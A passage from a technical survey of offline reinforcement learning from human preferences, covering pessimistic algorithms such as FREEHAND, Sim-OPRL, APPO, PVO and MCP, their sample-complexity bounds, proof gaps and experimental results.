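Few papers prove results about learning from comparisons with misspecified rewards. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that bounds for misspecified rewards must include an approximation error, which need not vanish with more preference data. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds that separate the statistical error from the misspecification error, but its learner is online and observes rewards, and it lists preference feedback as future work. It also assumes that the misspecification is bounded at every point, as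 $\eta$ is here.

Without such a bound, staying close to a reference policy may not be enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies a learner that maximises a wrong reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the reference. The penalty guarantees a good outcome if the errors in the reward are independent of the true reward and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. It can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, because the policy can then shift a tiny amount of probability to trajectories with enormous errors, which raises the estimated reward a lot while barely increasing the KL penalty. FREEHAND assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, which excludes such errors.

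Good data can also make up for a bad reward class. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves, for observed rewards, that a sufficiently pessimistic learner can find a near-optimal policy even when the rewards in the data are wrong, provided the data have a positive bias. This bias exists, for example, when every policy that stays within the data is near-optimal. FREEHAND behaves similarly when its slack is very large, since it then copies its reference whatever the quality of the reward class. Data from careful drivers would teach a car to drive carefully, but data that mix careful and reckless drivers would not, because the learner would need the reward to tell them apart.

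## What changes when the dynamics are unknown too?

Theorem 1 assumes that the learner knows how often each policy would produce each trajectory. For a car, this would mean knowing how other drivers react to every lane change. In practice the learner also has to estimate the dynamics. The log helps because each of its $2N$ drives records what followed every action, which is informative even without the passengers' votes. Zhan and colleagues use these records in an extended algorithm, FREEHAND-transition.

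### A second confidence set

For each step $h$, the learner considers a class of candidate transition models. It scores a candidate $P_h$ by the probability it assigns to the next states in the log:

$$L_h(P_h)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=0}^{1}\log P_h\big(s_{h+1}^{n,i}\mid s_h^{n,i},a_h^{n,i}\big).$$

As with the rewards, the algorithm keeps every transition model whose score is within a slack of the best. This slack is a constant times $\log(H\,\mathcal{N}_{P}(1/N)/\delta)$, where $\mathcal{N}_P$ is the bracketing number of the largest transition class. The factor $H$ comes from a union bound over the steps. The true dynamics stay in the retained set for the same reason the true reward does.

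Suppose the log contains ten motorway merges, one of which ended in a hard brake. The best estimate of the probability of a hard brake is 10%, but with a slack of 4 the learner keeps every value from below 0.1% up to 52%. With 100 merges and ten hard brakes, the upper limit falls to 21%. If a plausible reward subtracts 2 for a hard brake, the expected penalty for merging is 0.2 under the best estimate. In the worst case, it is 1.04 with the smaller log and 0.41 with the larger one.

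The planning rule now takes the worst case over rewards and dynamics together:

$$\widehat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}),\;P_h\in\mathcal{P}_h(\mathcal{D})}\Big(J(\pi;r,P)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

The minimum has to be taken jointly over rewards and dynamics because the worst dynamics depend on the reward. If the reward mainly penalises hard braking, the worst transition model makes it as frequent as is consistent with the log. If the reward mainly penalises delay, the worst model puts the car behind slow traffic.

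### The guarantee and its extra term

Theorem 4 of Zhan and colleagues adds one assumption to those of Theorem 1, that the transition classes contain the true dynamics. With high probability, the suboptimality is then at most

$$C_r\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}}\;+\;H\,r_{\max}\,C_P\sqrt{\frac{c\log(H\mathcal{N}_P(1/N)/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The reward term is the bound from Theorem 1. The transition term contains a new coverage coefficient:

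$$C_P=\max_h\ \sup_{P_h}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{tar}}}\big[\|P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_h^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim(\mu_{0}+\mu_{1})/2}\big[\|P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_h^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1^2\big]}}.$$

The norm adds up the absolute errors in the probabilities of all next states. Like $C_r$ for rewards, the coefficient compares a candidate's error in the situations the target policy reaches with its typical error in the logged ones. It is at most the square root of the step-level coverage, the largest ratio between how often the target policy takes an action in a state and how often that state and action appear together in the log.

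The transition term doesn't contain the link constant $\kappa$, because the learner observes next states directly instead of inferring them from votes. The dominant term therefore depends on the range of the rewards. With 20 steps, increasing the range from 1 to 10 raises $H r_{\max}$ from 20 to 200 and $\kappa$ from about 5 to about 22,000.

The transition term can still require a lot of data. With 20 steps, a coefficient of 1 and the constant set to 1, the learner needs 40,000 pairs per unit of the logarithm to bring the term below a tenth of the reward range. That comes to 4 million pairs for a small class with a logarithm of 100, and doubling the episode length quadruples the number. A table of transition probabilities for 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free entries per step, so its logarithm would be far larger. But the learner can shrink the transition term without new votes by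 adding unlabelled recordings of drives to the transition likelihood.

### How errors add up over an episode

The factor $H r_{\max}$ comes from replacing the true dynamics with a candidate model one step at a time. Let $P^{(h)}$ be a hybrid environment that follows the true dynamics up to and including step $h$ and the candidate model afterwards. Two neighbouring hybrids, $P^{(h)}$ and $P^{(h-1)}$, differ only in how they draw the next state at step $h$. The difference in the target's expected reward between them is

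$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P_h^\star(s'\mid s_h,a_h)-P_h(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\big)\,V(s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_h,a_h,s')\Big],$$

where the average runs over the beginnings of drives that the target policy produces under the true dynamics. $V$ is the expected reward of the whole drive, given everything up to $s'$, if the rest follows the candidate model.

This is the only place where the form of the reward matters. $V$ may depend on the entire history, such as whether the car has already braked hard once, but it always lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$. The difference is therefore at most $r_{\max}$ times the model's average error at step $h$. Adding up the $H$ replacements gives the factor $H r_{\max}$.

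Suppose the next state in a simulated drive differs from the real one with probability 1% at each step. Over 20 steps, about 18% of simulated drives depart from the real ones at some point. The reward of each such drive is off by at most $r_{\max}$, so the expected reward is off by at most $0.18\,r_{\max}$. The lemma of Zhan and colleagues gives a bound of $0.4\,r_{\max}$ here, because it adds the 20 errors without allowing for overlap and uses a norm that counts misplaced probability twice.

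Per-step models are therefore enough even for rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, and using them can make the coverage coefficient much smaller. Suppose the log takes the target's action half the time at each of 20 steps, independently. The step-level coverage is then 2, while the trajectory-level coverage is $2^{20}$, or about a million. The larger number would apply to a learner that estimated the probabilities of whole drives directly. It can still apply to the reward term, because the votes are about whole drives.

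The proof of Theorem 4 adds one step to the proof of Theorem 1. Let $\underline r$ and $\underline P$ be the plausible reward and dynamics that minimize the target's lead over the reference. As before, the suboptimality is at most the target's true lead minus this minimum. The proof first changes the reward from $r^\star$ to $\underline r$ while keeping the true dynamics, which adds the reward term to the bound. It then changes the dynamics from $P^\star$ to $\underline P$, which adds the transition term. Both changes involve only the target policy, so it is still enough for the log to cover the target.

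The guarantee against the reference no longer holds for every log size. If the target is the policy that produced one side of the logged pairs, the reward term disappears but the transition term remains, with $C_P$ at most $\sqrt2$. A policy that copies the reference no longer has a lead of exactly zero, because the rule evaluates the copy under the worst plausible dynamics and the reference under the real ones. A learner that can simulate the reference policy could restore the old guarantee by evaluating both under the same candidate dynamics, which would make the copy's lead zero under every candidate. The bound for other targets would then have a second transition term.

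### Pessimism about dynamics with known rewards

This treatment of the dynamics follows *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021), where the reward function is given and only the dynamics must be estimated. Its algorithm, Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization (CPPO), also chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over plausible models, and it competes with any policy that the data cover.

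The two methods define plausibility differently. Uehara and Sun keep the models within a certain total variation distance (half the norm in $C_P$) of the maximum likelihood estimate, while FREEHAND-transition compares log-likelihoods. Zhan and colleagues argue that log-likelihoods are usually easier to compute. The distance requires a sum over all possible next states, or an integral for positions and speeds, while the likelihood requires only the probabilities of the next states that occurred. The sets can also differ in shape. In the example with ten merges, a distance ball around 10% that reaches up to 52% contains every lower probability, including zero, but the likelihood set excludes zero because one merge ended in a hard brake.

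Uehara and Sun also show that structure in the environment weakens the coverage requirement. In a factored environment, where each component of the state depends on only a few others, the coverage condition applies to each factor separately. If the traffic light changes independently of the weather, the log doesn't need to contain every combination of the two. In a low-rank environment, where a short list of unknown features determines the transition probabilities, the log has to cover only the directions of the true features that matter for the target. These refinements should also apply to the transition term of Theorem 4, which measures model error in the same way, but they don't help with the reward term.

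### Asking about simulated drives

A learner that can't act in the environment may still be able to ask for preferences. For example, a hospital can't try out treatments just to see what happens, but it can ask doctors which of two treatment histories is better. Pace, Schölkopf, Rätsch and Ramponi study this setting in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The learner has logged trajectories without preference labels and must choose which pairs to ask about, with a budget of $N_p$ questions. A trajectory's reward is the sum of its per-step rewards.

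The simplest approach, used in Shin, Dragan and Brown's Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), is to ask for preferences between pairs of logged trajectories. One version draws pairs at random. Another picks the pair for which the plausible reward functions disagree most about the probability that one trajectory is preferred to the other.

Pace and colleagues propose Sim-OPRL, which asks about simulated drives instead. It fits a transition model to the log and then repeats four operations:

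1. For each plausible reward, it computes the best policy in a pessimistic version of the model. Together these policies form a set of candidates for the best policy.
2. It finds the two candidates whose simulated trajectories the plausible rewards disagree about most.
3. It simulates one trajectory from each and asks which is better.
4. It updates the set of plausible rewards.

When the budget is spent, it chooses the final policy pessimistically with respect to both rewards and dynamics.

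Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about the dynamics but seeks out uncertainty about the rewards, because votes can provide information about the reward but not about how traffic responds to a lane change. Asking about drives through situations that the log barely covers wouldn't help, because the final policy will avoid those situations. Asking only about drives from candidate policies also reduces the number of votes needed, since the learner doesn't need to know which of two terrible drives is worse.

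### Two bounds

Both of their theorems contain the same transition term,

$$\epsilon_T=H\,R_{\max}\,C_T\sqrt{\frac{c_T\log(H\mathcal{N}_T(1/N_o)/\delta)}{N_o}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range, $N_o$ is the number of logged transitions and $C_T$ is the coverage coefficient of the dynamics for the optimal policy. The remaining terms differ:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{logged pairs:}\quad & \epsilon_T+2\,\alpha\,\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{c_R\log(\mathcal{N}_R(1/N_p)/\delta)}{N_p}},\\
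\text{simulated pairs:}\quad & \epsilon_T+2\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c_R\log(\mathcal{N}_R(1/N_p)/\delta)}{N_p}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

$C_R$ compares the uncertainty about the optimal policy's trajectories with that about typical logged pairs. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for the most uncertain pairs. Simulation removes $C_R$ because the learner can generate trajectories from near-optimal policies instead of relying on the log to contain them.

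The proofs of both theorems have a gap. The likelihood argument bounds the average error of each plausible reward separately, but the proofs use it to bound the average, over pairs, of the largest disagreement between any two plausible rewards, which can be much bigger. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of pairs and 100 plausible rewards, each of which mispredicts the vote share by 0.5 on its own kind of pair and is correct on the rest. Each reward has an average error of 0.005, but the largest disagreement is 0.5 on every pair.

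For random pairs from the log, the bound holds if the coefficient $C_r$ of Zhan and colleagues replaces $C_R$, because their proof needs only the error of one reward. The bound for simulated pairs is harder to repair because its questions depend on earlier votes, while the lemma behind it assumes independent draws. A complete proof would probably need a measure such as the eluder dimension, which online theory uses to limit how often the learner's prediction can still be far off on a new question. *OPRIDE* (2026), which studies how to choose informative pairs within a fixed dataset, notes that generalized linear choice models have a finite eluder dimension. The claim that simulation removes the coverage requirement for rewards therefore rests mostly on the experiments so far.

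### The experiments

Pace and colleagues tested the methods on five problems. The Star MDP is a toy example with 5 states and 3 steps. Its 40 logged trajectories cover only two routes. Gridworld is a 4-by-4 grid with 150 logged episodes. MiniGrid-FourRooms is a maze. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot with a million logged transitions from a random policy. The sepsis simulator has 1,440 patient states, three treatments that can each be on or off, and 10,000 logged episodes.

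The table shows how many questions each method needed to come within 20 points of the optimal policy on a 0-to-100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals over six runs. The last column is for an adaptation of Chen and colleagues' online algorithm, which can act in the real environment.

| Problem | Most uncertain logged pairs | Simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
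| Gridworld | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| HalfCheetah (random log) | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Sepsis simulator | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

Random logged pairs needed 32, 105, 92 and 108 questions on the first four problems. Simulation needed fewer questions than either way of choosing pairs from the log. Compared with the most uncertain logged pairs, it needed about a quarter fewer on Gridworld, FourRooms and HalfCheetah, where the confidence intervals nearly overlap, and almost two thirds fewer on the sepsis simulator.

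Some of this advantage may come from the implementation, which gave Sim-OPRL more pairs to choose from. To save computation, the uncertainty baseline chose the best of only 45 logged pairs for each question. Sim-OPRL could choose from up to 1,000 simulated pairs, since it used five reward models, with one policy for each and ten simulated trajectories per policy.

The implementation also replaces the confidence sets with ensembles of five models, each trained on a random 90% of the data. It measures uncertainty by how much the models disagree and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the estimated reward. The multiples were set by hand, so the theorems don't cover the tested policies.

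### When simulation helps and when model error spoils it

The Star MDP shows why simulated pairs can be much better than logged ones. Every logged trajectory passes through a state with a negative reward. Because both trajectories in a logged pair incur this penalty, it largely cancels in the comparison, and the learner detects it very slowly. The log still contains enough transitions to simulate a route that avoids the state, and a single comparison between that route and a logged one gives direct evidence of the penalty. Simulation should help most in cases like this, where the log covers the individual steps of a good policy but its complete trajectories lack the differences needed to learn the reward.

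Simulation doesn't reduce the model error $\epsilon_T$, which is the same for logged and simulated pairs. To reach a total gap of $\epsilon$, the number of questions has to grow as $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. If the permitted gap is 20 points, raising the model error from 5 points to 15 cuts what is left for error from the votes from 15 points to 5, so the learner needs nine times as many questions. If the model error is more than 20 points, the bound doesn't guarantee the target with any number of questions. The learner can still do better by luck, because errors in the reward and the dynamics can cancel. Pace and colleagues give an example where a learner with the true reward picks an action worth 0.4, because the log leaves the effects of a better action worth 0.8 too uncertain. A learner that is also unsure of the reward rates the two actions equally and may pick the better one.

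The experiments agree with this trade-off. On the Star MDP, a smaller log sharply increased the number of questions needed, and returns fell when either the final policy or the simulations ignored uncertainty about the dynamics. On the sepsis simulator, Sim-OPRL needed three times as many questions as the online method, which could correct its model by acting. Better logged behaviour also reduced the number of questions. On HalfCheetah, learning from simulated pairs took 50 questions with a log from a random policy, 36 with one from a mediocre policy and 30 with one that also included expert behaviour. With only 30 questions and the random log, simulated pairs and logged pairs chosen for their uncertainty did about equally well, scoring 49 ± 9 and 47 ± 10.

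Expert data can also be too uniform. When the Star MDP's log came from a fully optimal policy, all its trajectories were the same, so it was impossible to learn from the log what other actions would do or which trajectories a person would reject.

Errors in the dynamics model affect which trajectories people are asked to compare more than they affect the validity of the answers. If the model simulates an impossible drive, a passenger's vote on it is still valid evidence about the reward, because the reward is defined for every trajectory. But the vote may be about a drive that no policy would produce. The argument assumes that people judge implausible drives by the same standards as real ones. The experiments couldn't test that assumption because all the labels came from the true reward function.

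*LEASE* (2024) also generates trajectories in a learned model, but labels them with a learned reward model, without further human feedback. These labels can't correct mistakes the reward model already makes, whereas each human answer in Sim-OPRL adds new evidence about the reward.

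## Can these algorithms be computed without losing the guarantee?

The guarantees so far hold for a policy that solves FREEHAND's planning problem exactly. Because that problem is hard in general, Zhan and colleagues sketch a version that gradient methods can handle. Three later algorithms, APPO, PVO and MCP, change the problem so that each step resembles ordinary neural network training, but each loses a different part of the original guarantee.

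### Where the difficulty comes from

Rewards that depend on the whole trajectory can make planning hard even when the confidence set contains only one reward. Suppose each step of an episode sets one variable to true or false, and the reward is 1 if the final settings satisfy a given logical formula. Finding the best policy then means solving the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. If the reward is a sum over steps, dynamic programming avoids this difficulty.

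The inner minimum is also hard to compute, because the learner can test whether a given reward is in the confidence set but has no list of the rewards in it. Each policy has its own worst reward, so the learner has to search the set again whenever the policy changes.

Standard convex optimisation can solve the exact problem when there are few states, the dynamics are known, the link is the sigmoid, and rewards are sums over steps and linear in known features. A policy is then fully described by how often it takes each action in each state at each step. The problem is convex because the policy's lead over the reference is linear in these frequencies and, separately, in the reward weights, and the likelihood set is convex.

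This structure breaks when the dynamics are unknown, because a drive's probability is a product of transition probabilities from many steps. All states at a given step also share one slack, so the learner can't find the worst-case dynamics separately for each state.

### Replacing the set with a penalty

Zhan and colleagues suggest dropping the constraint and penalising rewards that fit the votes badly. Their penalised problem is

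$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{G}}\ \Big(D_r(\pi)-\beta L(r)\Big),$$

where $D_r(\pi)$ is again the policy's lead over the reference and $L(r)$ is the log-likelihood. The multiplier $\beta$ replaces the slack $\zeta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the reward close to the best fit, while a small one gives the minimisation more freedom.

Let a network with parameters $\theta$ represent the policy and another with parameters $\lambda$ represent the reward. In each round, the learner simulates a trajectory $\tau'$ from the current policy, draws $\tau''$ from the reference and picks a random comparison $i$ from the log. The two gradient estimates are

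$$
\begin{aligned}
g_\theta &= r_\lambda(\tau')\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta,h}(a'_h\mid s'_1,a'_1,\ldots,s'_h),\\
g_\lambda &= \nabla_\lambda r_\lambda(\tau')-\nabla_\lambda r_\lambda(\tau'')-\beta N\,\nabla_\lambda\log P_{r_\lambda}(o^i\mid\tau^{i,0},\tau^{i,1}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The policy moves along $g_\theta$, which makes the actions of high-reward drives more likely. The reward function moves against $g_\lambda$, which lowers the reward of the policy's drive, raises the reward of the reference's drive, and moves the function towards a better fit to the votes.

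The formulas printed in the paper omit the logarithm in $g_\theta$ and the factor $N$ in $g_\lambda$. Without $N$, the penalty is $N$ times weaker than the objective requires.

### How much of Theorem 1 survives

Zhan and colleagues state no theorem for the penalised problem, but their proof adapts to it if the learner solves the problem exactly. Let $\ell_r = L(\widehat r)-L(r)$ be a reward's shortfall from the best fit. Adding the constant $\beta L(\widehat r)$ doesn't change the chosen policy, so each policy's score is

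$$F(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal{G}}\big(D_r(\pi)+\beta\,\ell_r\big).$$

With high probability, the true reward has a shortfall of at most $\zeta$, so $F(\widehat\pi)\le D_{r^\star}(\widehat\pi)+\beta\zeta$. The learner chose the policy with the highest score, so $F(\widehat\pi)\ge F(\pi_{\text{tar}})$. If $r$ is the reward that attains the minimum for the target, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\widehat\pi)\ \le\ \big[D_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{tar}})-D_r(\pi_{\text{tar}})\big]-\beta\,\ell_r+\beta\zeta.$$

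The likelihood argument bounds the bracket by $C_r\kappa\sqrt{c(\ell_r+\zeta)/N}$ for every reward in the class, not just for those in the confidence set. This bound grows more slowly in $\ell_r$ than the penalty $\beta\ell_r$ does, so even the worst shortfall gives a finite result:

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\widehat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{c\,C_r^2\kappa^2}{4\beta N}+2\beta\zeta.$$

Choosing $\beta$ proportional to $C_r\kappa/\sqrt{N\zeta}$ recovers the bound of Theorem 1 up to a constant, but it requires knowing the target's coverage coefficient, which setting FREEHAND's slack does not. Setting $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ avoids this requirement and keeps the $1/\sqrt N$ rate, but the bound grows with $C_r^2\kappa^2$ instead of $C_r\kappa$. If $\beta$ stays fixed as $N$ grows, the term $2\beta\zeta$ does not vanish.

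The guarantee relative to the reference also weakens. The bracket is zero when the target is the reference, so the learned policy can be worse than the reference by up to $\beta\zeta$.

On the small log of three drives, a learner that commits to one drive scores each drive relative to $y$, so $y$ always scores 0.

| $\beta$ | Score of $x$ | Score of $z$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.00 | −1.98 | $y$ |
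| 0.1 | 0.76 | −1.80 | $x$ |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0 | $x$ |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.13 | $z$ |

The learner picks $x$ for any $\beta$ between about 0.02 and 1.8, a range that contains $1/\sqrt{N}\approx 0.1$.

Gradient steps may not find the exact solution, though. Consider the objective $xy$, where one player changes $x$ to lower it and the other $y$ to raise it. If both take steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, each round multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $1+\eta^2$, so $x$ and $y$ spiral outwards. Zhan and colleagues are optimistic because Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes used a similar relaxation to turn CPPO, the algorithm of Uehara and Sun, into one that did well on standard offline benchmarks. Those results don't guarantee convergence on preference data.

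### APPO: a game between a policy and a model

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also use a penalty, but theirs has a theorem. Their algorithm, Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO), first fits a reward $\widehat r$ to $N_p$ labelled pairs by maximum likelihood. It then uses $N_u$ unlabelled pairs from the logging policy $\mu$ to measure how far any other reward departs from $\widehat r$:

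$$\mathcal{E}(r;\widehat r)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big[\big|\big(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big)-\big(\widehat r(\tau^0)-\widehat r(\tau^1)\big)\big|\Big].$$

For each policy, the algorithm picks the reward model that minimises $D_r(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r;\widehat r)$, with $\mu$ as the reference. It then looks for the policy with the largest remaining lead. Kang and Oh rejected the average log-likelihood as the penalty because their game has no multiplier in front of it. The bound above supports their decision, since an unweighted average corresponds to $\beta=1/N$ and leaves an error that never shrinks. A likelihood penalty with a suitable multiplier would also have worked.

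The proof considers the policy $\pi^t$ and the model's response $r^t$ in round $t$, and splits the loss against the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ into four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{r^\star}(\pi^\star)-D_{r^\star}(\pi^t)
=\;&\underbrace{D_{r^\star}(\pi^\star)-D_{\widehat r}(\pi^\star)}_{\text{fitting error}}
+\underbrace{D_{\widehat r}(\pi^\star)-D_{r^t}(\pi^\star)}_{\text{departure from the fit}}\\
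&+\underbrace{D_{r^t}(\pi^\star)-D_{r^t}(\pi^t)}_{\text{regret}}
+\underbrace{D_{r^t}(\pi^t)-D_{r^\star}(\pi^t)}_{\text{overestimate}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Let $C_{\text{tr}}$ be the trajectory-level coverage of $\pi^\star$. The departure from the fit is at most $C_{\text{tr}}\,\mathcal{E}(r^t;\widehat r)$, so choosing $\lambda>C_{\text{tr}}$ keeps it within the penalty $\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r^t;\widehat r)$. Because $r^t$ minimises the penalised lead, the overestimate is at most $\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r^\star;\widehat r)-\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r^t;\widehat r)$. The departure and the overestimate therefore add up to at most $\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r^\star;\widehat r)$. This bound and the fitting error both shrink as the number of votes grows.

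To control the regret, APPO multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta f^t(s,a))$ in each round, where $f^t$ estimates the action's total future reward under $r^t$, and then renormalises. It returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all $T$ rounds. The average regret of this mixture is at most $r_{\max}H\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/(2T)}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions.

#### Optimising a value function instead of a reward

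Computing the lead $D_r(\pi^t)$ normally requires simulating the policy. APPO avoids this by letting the model choose the value function $f$ directly. Given a policy, a value function implies a reward for each step, namely the value now minus the expected value at the next step. If braking has a value of 3 and the next state has an expected value of 2.5, the implied reward for braking is 0.5. The policy's lead over $\mu$ is then an average over logged states, so each round of APPO solves

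$$f^t=\arg\min_{f}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi^t)-f_h(s_h,a_h)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r_f;\widehat r).$$

The sum compares the policy's actions with the logged actions in the same way that Cheng and colleagues do in their critic. The implied reward $r_f$ uses a transition model fitted once to the unlabelled trajectories.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is a sum over steps and that the reward and transition classes are realizable. It also assumes that the value class $\mathcal F$ contains the value function of every policy under every candidate reward. If $C_{\text{tr}}$ is finite, the suboptimality against $\pi^\star$ is, with high probability, at most of order

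$$C_{\text{tr}}\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N_p}}
+r_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta),\,\log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)\}}{N_u}}
+r_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}},$$

where $\mathcal R$ and $\mathcal P$ are the classes of per-step rewards and transitions. Covering numbers can replace the class sizes when the classes are infinite.

To reach accuracy $\epsilon$, APPO needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labelled pairs but $1/\epsilon^4$ unlabelled ones. The policy in round $T$ depends on all earlier value functions, so the proof takes a union bound over about $|\mathcal F|^T$ possible policies. Since $T$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, the union bound adds a second factor of $1/\epsilon^2$ to the number of unlabelled pairs.

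With 20 steps, 4 actions, a reward range of 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, the regret bound requires about 28,000 rounds. If the logarithm of the value class is 10 and the constants are 1, the theorem then requires about 220 billion unlabelled pairs. With the same logarithm and a coverage coefficient of 1, FREEHAND's transition term requires about 400,000.

APPO's requirement for labelled data matches FREEHAND's in its dependence on $\epsilon$ but not on coverage, although Kang and Oh write that the two requirements match. FREEHAND's number of comparisons grows with $C_r^2$, which is at most $C_{\text{tr}}$, while APPO's grows with $C_{\text{tr}}^2$. If the optimal policy produces some trajectories up to 100 times as often as the log does, the coverage factor is at most 100 for FREEHAND and 10,000 for APPO.

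The proof also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimiser $f^t$ in every round. This is realistic when the value function is linear in known features. The sum and the implied reward are then linear in $f$, and the penalty averages absolute values, so the minimisation is a linear program. For neural networks the problem is not convex, as Kang and Oh acknowledge, and their practical version uses gradient steps.

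That version compares 25-step segments instead of whole episodes. It needs no transition model because it replaces the expected next value with the value of the next logged state. It also sets the weight between the two terms to a constant, 0.03 on the lead, while the theorem requires a weight that depends on the unknown $C_{\text{tr}}$.

### PVO: fitting a value function directly

*Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) eliminates the rounds. Its algorithm, Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO), fits a reward $\widehat r$ to the votes and a transition model $\widehat P$ to unlabelled trajectories. It then fits a single value function and returns the policy that takes the highest-valued action in every state.

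The key is a different implied reward, which assumes that the agent acts greedily afterwards:

$$r_{f,h}(s,a)=f_h(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\Big].$$

Rearranging this gives the Bellman optimality equation for the reward $r_f$. Every function $f$ is therefore the optimal value function for its own implied reward, and its greedy policy is optimal for that reward. The learner doesn't have to plan. It only has to find an $f$ whose implied reward agrees with the votes, which it does by minimising the value alignment loss:

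$$\widehat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N_u}\Big(\widehat r_f(\tau^{n,0})-\widehat r_f(\tau^{n,1})-\widehat r(\tau^{n,0})+\widehat r(\tau^{n,1})\Big)^2.$$

Here $\widehat r_f$ is the implied reward computed with $\widehat P$. Standard value learning matches the reward at every step, but with votes on whole trajectories, $\widehat r$ is only known to be accurate for differences between trajectory totals. The value alignment loss uses only those differences. Adding a constant to all values at one step changes neither the loss nor the greedy policy.

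The loss has no pessimistic term, and the proof shows what this costs. Since $\widehat\pi$ is optimal for $r_{\widehat f}$, its loss against $\pi^\star$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\widehat\pi)\le\big[D_{r^\star}(\pi^\star)-D_{r_{\widehat f}}(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[D_{r_{\widehat f}}(\widehat\pi)-D_{r^\star}(\widehat\pi)\big].$$

The last bracket is the learner's overstatement of its own policy's lead, which PVO, like any greedy learner, has to bound with data. The theorem therefore uses a coefficient $C_\mu(\mathcal F)$ that takes the worst case over the greedy policies of all functions in $\mathcal F$. With this coefficient, PVO needs

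$$N_p\approx\frac{C_\mu(\mathcal F)^2\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},\qquad
N_u\approx\frac{C_\mu(\mathcal F)^2V_{\max}^2H^2\big(\log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)+\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $V_{\max}$ bounds the value functions. The rate is $1/\epsilon^2$ for both kinds of data because the proof has no sequence of policies to cover with a union bound. The theorem formally assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains every policy's value function, but the proof uses only the optimal one.

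On the small log, PVO makes the greedy mistake. Each drive there is a single choice, so the implied reward is $f$ itself. Minimising the loss sets $f$ to the fitted reward, and the greedy policy picks $z$ because of one vote. More unlabelled recordings of $z$ wouldn't help, since they don't show what passengers think of it.

Kang and Oh also give a variant of APPO, called PAC, that restores pessimism. It keeps APPO's rounds but uses the squared value alignment loss instead of the absolute one. PAC needs coverage of only the optimal policy, and the number of labelled pairs it needs grows at most linearly in $C_{\text{tr}}$ instead of quadratically. However, its analysis again uses a union bound over policies, so the amount of unlabelled data it needs again grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. They note that PAC and APPO need slightly stronger coverage than FREEHAND when coverage is measured by reward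 errors, because the worst case then has to include the implied reward of every value function and policy that the algorithm might use.

The practical version of PVO keeps its policy close to the logged actions, which the greedy policy in the theorem need not do. It trains a separate state-value network with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so its estimates approach the highest value among the logged actions. It then trains the policy to imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values.

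Like APPO's code, it uses the logged next state instead of a transition model. This is exact if the dynamics are deterministic, as in many simulators. If the next state is random, the squared loss also includes the variance of the next state's value, which biases training toward value functions that vary too little.

### MCP: planning with a pessimistic model

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the value class instead of the rounds. Their algorithm, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), stays closest to FREEHAND's version for unknown dynamics. It fits a reward $\widehat r$ and transition models $\widehat P_h$ by maximum likelihood, then replaces both confidence sets with penalties:

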